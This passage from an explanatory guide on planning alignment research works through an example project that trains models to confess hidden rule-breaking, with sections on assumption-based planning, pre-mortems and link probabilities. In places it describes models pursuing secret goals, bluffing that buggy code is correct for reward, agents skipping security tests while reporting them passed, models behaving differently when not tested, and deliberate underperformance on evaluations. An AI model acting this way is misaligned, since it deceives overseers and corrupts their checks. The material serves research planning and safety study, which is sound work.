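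This is good evidence that small open models can learn to report on themselves, but the committee can't tell from the score how many false alarms to expect, and the cheating test had only 40 transcripts. A more important result for the third link is that two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, apparently because they didn't share the first model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). If the honesty team's method works in a similar way, the team can't give the developer a separate checking model and has to ask it to change the training of its own model, which is a much bigger request. That request would be easier to make because the researchers preserved the original model's abilities by adding training that kept its ordinary behaviour close to what it had been.

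The closest evidence for the second link comes from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), which used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4.1, a commercial model. In each of the 770 short training examples, the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. The researchers then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more, and told it not to reveal the goal. When they asked directly about hidden goals, the original model consistently denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted its goal and almost never confessed to one it did not have.

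So an outside team can test a method like this on a commercial model without special permission, at least where the company sells fine-tuning. But frontier models are now far more capable than GPT-4.1, and the secret goals came from written instructions. Li and colleagues caution that a model that picked up a goal in training might behave differently and might not be able to state that goal.

The fourth link looks fragile. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how training a model by rewarding correct answers affects its honesty. In one experiment, a small model judges whether a program is correct. Tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, so the answer "correct" always earns a reward *b*, even when the program is buggy. The answer "buggy" earns a reward *r* only if the model also supplies an input that makes the program fail.

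If the model finds such an input with probability *p* when it tries, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*, so honesty should survive if *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. One of the models had a *p* of 0.735. If both answers earn the same reward, its ratio is 0.735 and it does better by bluffing. In the experiments, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty. Runs that started below 1 tended to collapse unless the model improved quickly enough at finding bugs. Raising the reward for "buggy" only helps up to a point, because at a ratio of 3 two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

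Bottman and Oblomkov's result shows how later training could undo the honesty team's work, through rewards set by staff who may never have read the team's paper. It doesn't show that this would happen, because they didn't start with models trained to confess. The team can therefore replace "survives later training" with the more easily checked condition that no later stage of training rewards the model more, on average, for an unchecked claim of success than for an honest admission.

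### A rival route and a way to do harm

Drawing a rival route to the same decision shows whether the project adds anything and gives the team an alternative if a link fails. For example, the committee could learn about the skipped tests from a probe on the model's internal activity instead of asking the model. Bottman and Oblomkov found some support for this on one of their logic tasks. After a model had started bluffing, they could still recover the right answer from its internal activity, using a probe fitted beforehand. If the fourth link is as fragile as it looks, working on probes may be more useful.

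The team's own method might also help even if no one trusts the reports. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, training the observer made the model easier to monitor, on average, by every other method the researchers tried. If the honesty team's method has the same effect, a developer could ignore the confessions and still have a model that is easier to monitor.

Researchers often also add a career route. Aird counts testing one's fit for research and building skills and contacts as paths to impact, and Effective Thesis considers a map stronger if it includes them. These benefits can be worth more than a first project's findings. But the honesty team would learn something from most well-run projects, so a career route gives it little reason to choose this project over another.

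The Agile Initiative suggests looking for harms by asking for "theories of no change", which are reasons the project might have no effect, and "theories of negative change", which are reasons it might make things worse. For the honesty team, one theory of no change is that the committee already knows the agent skips tests and plans to release it anyway.

The method could make things worse. Li and colleagues found that their training made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the operator's instructions when a user's conflicted with them. Compliance fell from 72 percent to 61 percent, and they traced the drop to teaching the model to give false answers that it could later admit. Companies use operator instructions to set limits that users can't remove, so a developer that adopted the method might get a more honest model that is also easier to misuse.

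The other danger is false reassurance. Li and colleagues' model admitted its secret goals but was no less likely to carry them out. If later training removed the honesty but not the rule-breaking, the confessions would stop, and the committee might conclude that the agent had improved. It might even drop slower checks that would have caught the problem. In that case, a failure of the fourth link would leave the hospitals worse off than if the team had done nothing.

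### Other places to start

Backward mapping works best when the goal is well defined and an identifiable person can act on the answer. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change* connects this to a distinction by Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance. Under the "product model", research is valuable because it answers specific important questions. Under the "asset model", it is valuable more for the expertise, contacts and shared knowledge that a field can use in unforeseen situations. Working backwards suits the product model. In a young field that doesn't yet know its main problems, working backwards may lead a team to a precise answer that nobody needs. Planners can also settle on the first path they find when others would be easier.

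Working forwards, or forward chaining, a team starts with its skills or an existing project and asks who could use the results. If the honesty team is unusually good at fine-tuning models, this takes advantage of that skill and may reveal uses that nobody would have found by working backwards from the harm. It also makes wishful thinking easy, because nearly any technical result could conceivably help someone, and a team may stop too early, with a chain like "do research, publish, AI is safer". Glade (2025), in *Focusing on what matters*, recommends working both forwards from what an organisation is comparatively good at and backwards from what the world most needs. Aird also favours a mixture, and thinks researchers should probably move towards forward chaining over time, which seems reasonable if experience gives them a better sense of which results people use.

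Some people test a plan by telling one specific story in which it succeeds. For the honesty team, the story might begin in March 2028, with a developer three weeks from releasing a coding agent. Its staff give the agent 2,000 practice jobs and then ask whether it skipped any required steps. In 60 cases it admits reporting security tests it never ran, and an engineer confirms 52 of those cases. The committee goes ahead with the release but doesn't let the agent approve its own code. A month later, a human reviewer finds a flaw that would have let attackers into a hospital's records.

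Every added detail makes a story less likely, so one this detailed is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere. That would be a serious fault in a forecast, but the story only has to show that at least one route exists. If the team can't describe a single believable way for its work to prevent harm, it has learned something important that the vague version would have hidden. The team learns much less if it succeeds, because people with a good imagination can nearly always think of something, and a believable story doesn't show that the route is likely or that the project beats the alternatives. It helps to show the story to someone who has worked on a release and ask which sentence couldn't happen. They might say that developers settle an agent's permissions months before launch, so three weeks is far too late.

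The team can also tell a story of failure and look for places to interrupt it. In one such story, training rewards an agent for finishing jobs quickly, and the agent learns to skip security tests and report that they passed. Staff believe it, the committee approves the release, hospitals install the software, and attackers find a security hole. Breaking any one of these steps would prevent this disaster. People can often describe failure more concretely than success. A story of failure also shows several places to intervene, while backward mapping tends to follow one path.

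The value of blocking a story depends on how much of the danger it accounts for. Each time a team blocks a likely failure, it should encourage someone who expects AI development to go fairly well unless something specific goes wrong, but someone who expects disaster by default will still see many other routes to it. The story's explanation of the cause may also be wrong. If agents report false test results because they lose track of what they have run, and not because training rewards speed, changing the rewards won't help.

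The honesty team's failure story shows that the developer could instead run the security tests on a separate system and never ask the agent whether they passed. That would probably cost less than a new training method, and it wouldn't depend on the model's honesty. The team would then have to go back to the top of its map and choose a harm that ordinary checks can't catch. For example, an agent might approve a medical device after claiming to have weighed every fault report, when no log can show whether it did.

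## Listing the assumptions and choosing which to watch

Each of the five links in the honesty team's map depends on conditions that the team can't bring about. Most of these conditions, such as developers continuing to release models, are safe enough to ignore, but a few could make the project fail if they don't hold. Assumption-based planning is a method for finding those few and deciding what to do about them. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for the US Army, which had been planning up to thirty years ahead by extrapolating trends. Trends are a poor guide when the future is very uncertain, and the end of the Cold War made even the next few years uncertain.

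Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps, which start from a plan that somebody has already made:

1. Find the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Name signposts, which are events that would show an assumption failing or holding.
4. Plan shaping actions, which usually make an assumption likelier to hold.
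5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* applies the steps to a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes that the guest is free, the weather holds and the car starts. The assumption that the guest is free is load-bearing, and on a first date it is also vulnerable. A forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Taking an unreliable car in for repair is a shaping action. Asking to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedge, because it does nothing to keep your own car running.

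An assumption is "load-bearing" here only if its failure would force a significant change of plan, however much people care about it. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and spent a lot of money preparing to. But it would have kept the same plan if it had to fight alone, so Dewar and colleagues did not count this assumption as important. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and its plan would have been in serious trouble if they were not. The honesty team would very much welcome a law requiring honesty tests, but it would run the same experiments without one.

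An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false before a chosen date. Without a date, every assumption would count as vulnerable. The honesty team might choose the end of 2028.

Planners tend to ask what will happen when they should ask what could happen. To counter this, RAND asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking after thirty years asleep and having to work out the Army's role. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought would matter. An alignment team could try the same exercise with a few colleagues. Someone who wakes in December 2028 and wants to know whether the honesty method is any use might ask whether people still decide how models are trained.

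### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

One way to find unstated assumptions is to take each link and ask what would have to be true for it to hold. For a developer to adopt the honesty method, its staff must see false reports as a problem worth training time, and they must not already have a better method of their own. The company must also be willing to have its model's admissions on record. The team had probably never considered that a lawyer might object because a written admission that the company ignored would look terrible in court.

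The other way is to start from what the plan tells people to do, and ask what kind of world would make that sensible. Dewar and colleagues found that choices are more revealing than virtues. "We will stress offensive operations" implies something about the expected enemy, but "we will produce the highest quality soldiers" implies very little, because no army would aim for the opposite. "We will do rigorous experiments" is uninformative for the same reason. The honesty team's real choices presuppose more:

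- The team will spend a year on small open models. This presupposes that developers will still train their models in a broadly similar way when the year is over.
- It will write a paper for the developer's training staff. This presupposes that people choose the training methods. If AI agents do most of the sifting, they may need code and a test they can run.
- It will ask the model, after each job, whether it skipped a step. This presupposes that one model did the job. If several agents shared it, the one that answers may not know what the others skipped.

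Gaps in a plan can also reveal assumptions. Dewar and colleagues argued that the Army was relying on its long-range weapons, and part of their evidence was that Army documents never discussed what to do if those weapons failed. The honesty team's map similarly has nothing about who will check the admissions if the model makes a thousand in a week.

### Signposts, shaping actions and hedges for two links

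The team can now apply the remaining steps to its two most doubtful outside links. The dates and thresholds here are invented, but a real team would need equally specific ones.

| | A developer adopts the method | The model's honesty survives later training |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | The training staff will change how they train their own model to use an outsider's method | No later stage rewards an unchecked claim of success more than an honest admission |
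| **Signpost** | By 30 June 2027, no frontier developer has committed computing time to a trial | By 31 October 2027, an open model trained to confess has gone through ordinary reward training and admits less than 80% of what it admitted before |
| **Shaping action** | Ask training staff now which ability tests the method must pass, and run those tests | Give the staff who set rewards a quick way to compare the average reward for each kind of answer |
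| **Hedge** | Write the honesty tests so that outside evaluators can run them on a finished model | Fit a probe to the model's internal activity before the reward training starts, and keep it |

A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. Friendly emails from a developer would be a bad signpost because they take almost no effort to send. Computing time is expensive, so a developer that commits some is probably serious.

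The signpost for the second link is less direct, because outsiders can't see a developer's rewards and have to use an open model as a stand-in. The team has good reason to worry if the open model's honesty collapses, but it learns less if that honesty survives, since a developer's later training may be much longer and use different rewards.

Some uncertainties are never settled by a single event. Dewar and colleagues wanted a sign that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and decided that even several peacekeeping missions would be ambiguous. Planners then have to judge how much evidence on each side is enough. Sometimes they can watch for a specific event, as in a case Dewar and colleagues retell about the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a huge gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed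 high. Its planners worried that a reforming Soviet Union would sell cheap gas to Europe, so they listed the politicians and economists who might lead such reforms. In 1985 two people on the list, Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, began working together in Moscow. Shell had also hedged by cutting the platform's costs and refusing to overpay for oil fields. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

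No team can carry out every shaping action and hedge at once. Dewar and colleagues' rule is to wait if a warning will come early enough to act on, or if the action would still work quickly after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, planners should consider acting now. The honesty team should fit its probe early, as Bottman and Oblomkov did with theirs, because it may be unable to fit a good one once its model starts to bluff. The team can probably wait until June 2027 to find an evaluator to run the honesty tests, as long as the tests are already in a form an evaluator can use.

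### A map of beliefs

Some assumptions underlie a whole field, and no single project's map is likely to mention them. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, posted online in 2019, was an early attempt to diagram them. Its boxes contain questions that alignment researchers disagreed on, and its arrows connect the answers to other questions, possible dangers and kinds of research. An arrow means that one belief partly supports another but doesn't prove it.

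One box covers whether current machine learning methods can, without fundamental changes, reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Researchers who think so have good reason to experiment on today's models, while those who doubt it may prefer to study the theory of intelligence. The honesty team in effect assumes that current methods can reach AGI, though none of its five links includes this assumption. Another box covers whether AI will reach that level in a sudden leap, which would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes.

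The diagram was meant to help researchers find the source of their disagreements, so it left out premises that nearly everyone in the field accepted. A planner also needs to examine those shared premises, because nobody is checking them. A commenter pointed out that the hypotheses were all technical. For example, the diagram had no box for whether AI researchers will be cautious by default, and two of the honesty team's links depend on that. It also gave no dates or signposts, so it couldn't help a reader notice when events had settled a disagreement.

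### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Few AI organisations publish the assumptions behind their safety work, though Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has published eight. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, listed five for Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and explained what depends on each:

| Assumption | What rests on it |
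|---|---|
| Developers will keep building frontier AI through learning and search, with growing amounts of computing power and data | DeepMind concentrates on safety methods that fit current training |
| AI abilities will not stop at the human level | People can't oversee AI unaided, so AI has to help |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030 | Methods must be ready to use at short notice, so slower theoretical work is left to others |
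| AI that does research could speed up AI progress | Safety research must speed up too, with AI's help |
| General abilities will not make large jumps unless the inputs do | DeepMind can test its methods as it goes and postpone some risks from much more capable systems |

Shah and colleagues also described two ways the first assumption could fail. If progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a different way of building AI replaced the current one, they would have to rethink their whole approach. Many lists of assumptions leave out this kind of detail, but readers need it to judge which failure to worry about.

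The fourth assumption looks most different by late 2026. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues could only argue that acceleration was plausible. One of their arguments used a simple model in which AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power. Progress in this model accelerates when *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is greater than 1. The best data came from computer chess and gave an *r* of 0.83. Estimates for other fields were mostly above 1, but too uncertain to be conclusive.

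More direct evidence now comes from a November 2026 report on Anthropic, another frontier developer, by METR, which evaluates AI models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR found abilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. The last finding also makes a stall less likely, which supports the first assumption. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that DeepMind's head has credited the same process for the company's recent gains. A company has reasons to say this about its own products, so METR's measurement is the better signpost.

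Faster progress alone doesn't count against the fifth assumption, because Shah and colleagues defined a jump relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort rather than to time. If AI does ten times as much research and abilities leap within a month, the assumption still holds. They accepted that such a leap could happen. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the assumption had failed, because they would need to know how much research a company's AI systems had done. A safety team with a month to respond would be in trouble whether or not the assumption held.

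The plan therefore depends on an assumption outside the list of five, that AI will speed up safety research about as much as other AI research. Shah and colleagues expected this in the near future, because both kinds of research involve tasks such as writing code and building datasets. They thought the longer term was hard to predict, and left what to do about an imbalance to future work. Postponing this was reasonable in April 2025. With progress at twice its earlier speed, the assumption may be the most important one in the plan, and a natural signpost would be a regular comparison of how much AI speeds up each kind of research.

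They also postponed addressing the risk that a model's goals drift as it learns on the job, because they judged that models were still poor at that kind of learning. They said it was important to keep monitoring this ability, but named no test score or date for revisiting the risk, so a team could go on monitoring indefinitely.

### Declaring assumptions and justifying them

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identified three assumptions behind this argument:

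- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real, dangerous one.
- The evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can.

They thought developers might be able to justify these when the danger is a person misusing the model, since experts can work out what an attacker would try. They saw no clear way to do so when the model itself might act against its developers, because it could deliberately do badly on the test or find a route that no person had noticed.

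Barnett and Thiergart listed seven more assumptions behind predictions of what future models will be able to do. The most important is that a milder ability will appear as a warning before the dangerous one, early enough for evaluators to notice and stop. They argued that nobody can currently justify this assumption.

Shah and colleagues were more confident about gradual progress. They found that most reported sudden gains on a task were no more than 50 percentage points. They knew of only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90 percent in one step, and their two examples involved a roughly tenfold increase in computing power. They considered smaller jumps tolerable because the most serious harms require complex plans, which a model must perform reliably to carry out. This argument is less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker who can easily try again may not need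 a reliable model.

The two papers also differ on how much evidence an assumption needs. Shah and colleagues are willing to plan around an assumption with fairly strong support, provided they stay ready to revise it. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development of a high-risk system would stop if the justifications fell short. Since they believed several assumptions can't yet be justified, their rule would probably halt such development immediately.

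If the gap between the warning ability and the dangerous one turned out not to exist, evaluators would get no warning, and it might be too late for a remedy. Under RAND's rule about timing, developers should therefore prepare for this failure now. The rule doesn't determine whether that preparation should be a halt or something milder, such as tighter security and more frequent tests.

### Lists that are too long or too safe

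A list of assumptions has no natural end. Dewar accepted that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of them, most of them trivial. Dewar and colleagues set no limit, though they remarked that 2,000 is clearly too many. If a list has to be cut, they recommended ranking assumptions by how likely each is to fail and how much its failure would matter. They also advised against cutting early, because planners would once have dismissed the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely. In the Army project they found 23 assumptions and explored four in detail, which seems about right for a small alignment team too.

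A worse problem is that people tend to write down the assumptions they feel comfortable with. RAND's own work supports this. Fifteen of the Army's 23 assumptions were explicit in its documents, and the researchers had to infer the other eight. They published a sample of both kinds and judged in retrospect that only the inferred assumptions in that sample were arguably load-bearing.

Planners leave some assumptions off the list because mentioning them is awkward. The Army's planners had not stated their assumption that there would still be a separate army in fifteen years. The honesty team may prefer not to mention its assumption that no developer already has a better method in-house. Dewar and colleagues suggested reviewing such assumptions in private if necessary. Dewar also recommended showing the list to an outsider and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners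 could think of, since people enjoy adding something obvious that everyone else missed.

Most of the evidence that these methods improve plans comes from the people who invented them, and Dewar admitted that it's hard to count surprises that never happened. In Dewar's experience, a typical exercise turns up one or two hidden assumptions that matter. In late 2000, for example, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed that they should think about a downturn, and the market fell before they had got very far.

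## Running a pre-mortem

A list of assumptions is only useful if somebody is willing to write down the awkward ones. A pre-mortem is meant to make that easier by having the team imagine that its project has failed and asking everyone to write down why. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, devised the method. He argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that many projects fail because people with doubts keep quiet about them during planning.

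### The procedure

The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a worksheet adapted from an earlier book by Klein, allows about an hour for the session and a few sheets of paper for each person. These are Klein's steps, with one addition, the fifth:

1. Everyone who works on the project meets and goes over the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the worksheet, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members have stopped speaking to each other.
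3. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, each of the others reads out a different one, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. The group ranks the reasons by how likely each one is and how much damage it would do.
6. The project manager goes through the list and changes the plan.

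A team with eight reasons can skip the ranking, but a team with forty needs it because nobody will make forty changes to a plan. Koller and Lovallo, who write about corporate decisions, add that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. In a small research group, the person who came up with the project can take part while a colleague from another group leads.

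Even when a leader asks for criticism, it is hard to tell colleagues that a plan they want to succeed might fail. McDermott (2023) describes a 2022 class in which Klein gave people an odd agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke up about it. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells everyone to assume the project has failed, so people only have to explain why, and a colleague with a good explanation looks perceptive instead of disloyal. McDermott first encountered the exercise as a new graduate at Klein's company and remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that a newcomer belonged there.

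In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planners of military air campaigns. A member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers had a much faster version, which they had also been reluctant to mention.

Koller and Lovallo recommend holding the session after the decision to go ahead, so that people who name a risk aren't threatening the project. This makes it easier to be candid, but a team might then respond to a fatal objection by just adjusting the timetable. Researchers who can still switch projects easily should probably be willing to reconsider the decision based on what comes up in the session.

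### What the experiments measured

Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he said found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". People still repeat this claim, but it misstates the result. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants produced about 30 percent more reasons, and that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons.

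The past is more certain than the future (Caruso, Maglio and Van Boven, 2025), so looking back and being certain usually go together. Mitchell and colleagues varied them separately and found that people explained an event at greater length when it was definite, and that it mattered little whether the event was in the past or the future. A leader who asks why the project "might have failed" therefore leaves out the certainty, which seems to be what works.

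Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the pre-mortem with other kinds of criticism in an experiment presented at the 2010 ISCRAM conference on information systems for crisis response and management. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, some wrote a critique, some listed pros and cons, some listed only cons, and a control group did none of these. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than any other method, and about twice as much as either kind of list, according to Collins. Confidence rose again when people proposed solutions, most of all in the pre-mortem group.

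Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The experiment didn't test whether the flu plan would have worked, so it can't show whose confidence was closest to the truth. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, but this study didn't test whether its plan would have worked either. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals didn't differ measurably, which is mildly encouraging for a researcher who works alone.

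Gallop (2017), in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, also examined the quality of the reasons. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Experts scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they suggested better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to name the unpleasant surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the scenario was based. This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem improves a list as well as lengthening it, though the experiment had only about twenty teams. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reports a similar result from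 an earlier experiment, in which 111 auditors looked for the risk of fraud.

Asking each person for a very long list can backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, studied 227 students who were taking an exam. A few minutes before the exam, students who had listed nothing rated their likelihood of success at 7.0 on an 11-point scale. Those who had tried to list twelve ways to fail rated it at 8.0, almost the same as those who had listed three ways to succeed. It is hard to think of twelve ways to fail, and the students seem to have concluded from the difficulty that failure was unlikely. Klein's few minutes of writing are probably enough, since the group can combine many short lists. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reports that teams there identified up to 60 risks in about half a day's work.

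None of these numbers shows that pre-mortems improve projects, and the evidence on that is much thinner. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams that held pre-mortems early in year-long projects. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many worried that their game was too complicated, but few simplified it.

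*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a similar gap between worry and action. In four studies with 2,345 participants, people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a pre-mortem became less confident, but they did no more than the other participants to improve their results. They also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Participants worked alone, and a team might do better because its members can challenge each other's excuses.

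*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment that measured performance. Working in small teams, 48 trainee officers completed six unfamiliar field challenges, using a short pre-mortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the pre-mortem they planned better, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. But people find out quickly whether they have failed a field challenge, while an alignment team may wait years for a developer to act on its work. No trial seems to have followed research projects to see whether a pre-mortem changed what they achieved. Since a pre-mortem takes only an hour, a team can reasonably try one anyway.

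### A pre-mortem for the honesty team

Suppose the honesty team has finished its list of assumptions and holds a session. The leader says that it is December 2028 and that the method has done no good at all. After five minutes of writing, the team has these reasons among others:

| Reason for the failure | Already on the assumption list? | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's training staff never tried the method | Yes | None, because the team has already set a deadline for this |
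| A lawyer stopped the developer from keeping the model's admissions | Yes | Ask about this in the first conversation with the developer |
| The only person who understood the training code left | No | A second person learns to run it |
| The model passed our published honesty test and carried on as before when nobody was testing it | No | Build a second test and keep it private |

The last reason is the most valuable because it exposes the team's unwritten assumption that a model that confesses in the test will also confess at work. The team plans to publish the test so that other people can check the results, but a developer could then train on it, perhaps by accident. The model might learn to recognize the test's format, which is a short job with an obvious rule, followed by a question about whether it broke the rule. On a long coding job that looked nothing like the test, it would keep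 skipping security tests and reporting that they had passed.

The team's signposts would have missed this, since the developer would still have committed computing time. The open model would also still have admitted more than 80 percent of what it admitted before, because the team planned to count admissions with the same test. The committee that approves releases would then have seen an excellent score and become less cautious.

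So the team writes a second set of jobs that it will never publish. They look like ordinary work, and a separate log records whether the model skipped a step. If the model admits 90 percent of its rule-breaking on the public test and 50 percent on the private one, the public score is badly misleading. Adding the private test might take an extra month, and the result wouldn't be conclusive, because a capable model may recognise the private jobs as tests too.

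Gandhi's results suggest adding a question to the session. The developer is at fault in the first two reasons in the table, and a team can fill a page with reasons like those. The leader could ask everyone for one more reason that is the team's own fault. Somebody might then write that they were proud of the test and never invited an outsider to break it.

The team could also repeat the exercise later. Dickinson proposes a second session halfway through a project, citing research that found teams were most open to changing how they worked around then. For the honesty team, a good time would be after it has results on small open models but before it approaches a developer.

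### ERA's failure conditions

Few organisations in the field publish the ways they might fail, but the ERA Cambridge Fellowship did so in 2023. ERA ran an eight-week paid programme for people who wanted to try research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Along with its theory of change, it listed five "failure conditions":

| Failure condition | ERA's risk level |
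|---|---|
| The programme puts fellows off the field and they leave it | Moderate |
| Fellows don't learn the skills they need | Low |
| Fellows make few useful contacts | Moderate |
| Fellows are less satisfied than expected | Low |
| Fellows produce little useful research | Moderate |

ERA also gave each condition a remedy and the factors that would affect it. In a short, perceptive note on satisfaction, it warned of the opposite failure, "goodharting". The word comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Staff could raise the survey scores without improving the fellowship, much as a developer could raise the score on the honesty test.

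Nearly all of these failures would show up in the fellows, during the programme or soon after. None describes a fellowship that runs well but makes no difference, for example because the fellows would have entered the field anyway or because there were no jobs for them. ERA was clearly aware of this problem, since it said in its theory of change that it would affect careers counterfactually and asked readers how to tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes". But it left the question open and didn't add this kind of failure to the ones it was guarding against.

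The remedies are also rather undemanding. They include regular surveys, follow-ups with former fellows, better networking events and help with publishing, most of which a good programme would do anyway. If the pre-mortem had started from excellent survey scores but no effect on existential risk, such remedies would have been harder to propose, and ERA might have compared its fellows with applicants it had narrowly rejected.

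### When a funder will read it

People gain respect by naming an embarrassing failure in a private session, but naming it in a grant application could lose the team its funding. One executive in Klein's article suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Few applicants would tell a funder that their project will probably end when the lead researcher loses interest. They are more likely to choose failures that already have a remedy or that would be somebody else's fault, and to rate them all as moderate.

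Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used pre-mortems in government, worried that support for the strategy would suffer if the press or Congress learned of the results, or even that a session had taken place. They therefore worked quietly with a trusted group and kept no written record. They also warned that participants could use the exercise to water down a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. An applicant who expects a funder to penalise every risk faces the same temptation, and may propose a safe study that would change nothing even if it succeeded.

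A research team should keep a record of the session so it can check later which failures it foresaw. It can hold the session before anyone opens the application form, keep the full list private, and write a separate account for the funder. Coefficient Giving, for example, asks applicants to discuss significant risks in proportion to their size, so the honesty team could explain why it is building a private test and what result would make it stop. If the lead researcher is likely to get bored, the team needs to tell the funder that too, and preferably name who would take over.

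## Finding the weakest link, with numbers

A pre-mortem gives a team a list of ways to fail. To decide whether to spend the next six months on more experiments or on talking to developers, the team also needs a way to compare the links in its pathway. It can estimate the probability of each link and multiply the estimates. These will be guesses, and experienced researchers barely agree on which of two proposals is better, so the exact total deserves little trust. Comparisons between two links are more reliable, because an error in any other link affects both sides equally.

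The table gives an invented probability for each of the honesty team's five links. Each number is the chance that the link holds if every earlier link has held, so the 0.6 for the fourth link applies only where a developer has already adopted the method.

| Link | Probability | Total if this link rises by 0.2 | Total if this link is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The method works on small open models | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
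| 2. It works on frontier models | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| 3. A developer adopts it | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 4. Staff apply it properly and the honesty lasts | 0.6 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 5. The reports change a harmful decision | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.036 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.018, so the project has just under a 2% chance of preventing the harm, even though no single link looks hopeless.

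Adoption is the weakest link. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the total to 0.030, while raising the first link from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts it only to 0.025. The same absolute gain always raises the total most at the weakest link, because the gain is multiplied by the other four probabilities, and their product is largest when the smallest number is left out. The same proportional gain has an equal effect at every link, so making any one of the five a fifth more likely raises the total by a fifth, to about 0.022.

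"Fix the weakest link" is good advice only if raising any link by ten percentage points takes about the same time and money, which is rarely true. Suppose six months of experiments would raise the first link from 0.5 to 0.7, but six months of emails and meetings would raise adoption only from 0.3 to 0.35. The experiments would bring the total to 0.025 and the meetings would bring it to 0.021, so the team should run the experiments. To choose which link to work on, the team needs to compare how much the total rises for each month or dollar spent.

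### Importance measures

Engineers face the same choice when deciding which part of a machine to improve first, and they use importance measures to make it. Rausand's *Component Importance* describes several. The best known, Birnbaum's measure from 1969, is the rate at which the reliability of the whole system changes as one part becomes more reliable. It is also the probability that the part is critical, meaning that the system will work if the part works and fail if it doesn't. For adoption, this is the chance that the other four links all hold, which is 0.06, compared with 0.036 for the first link.

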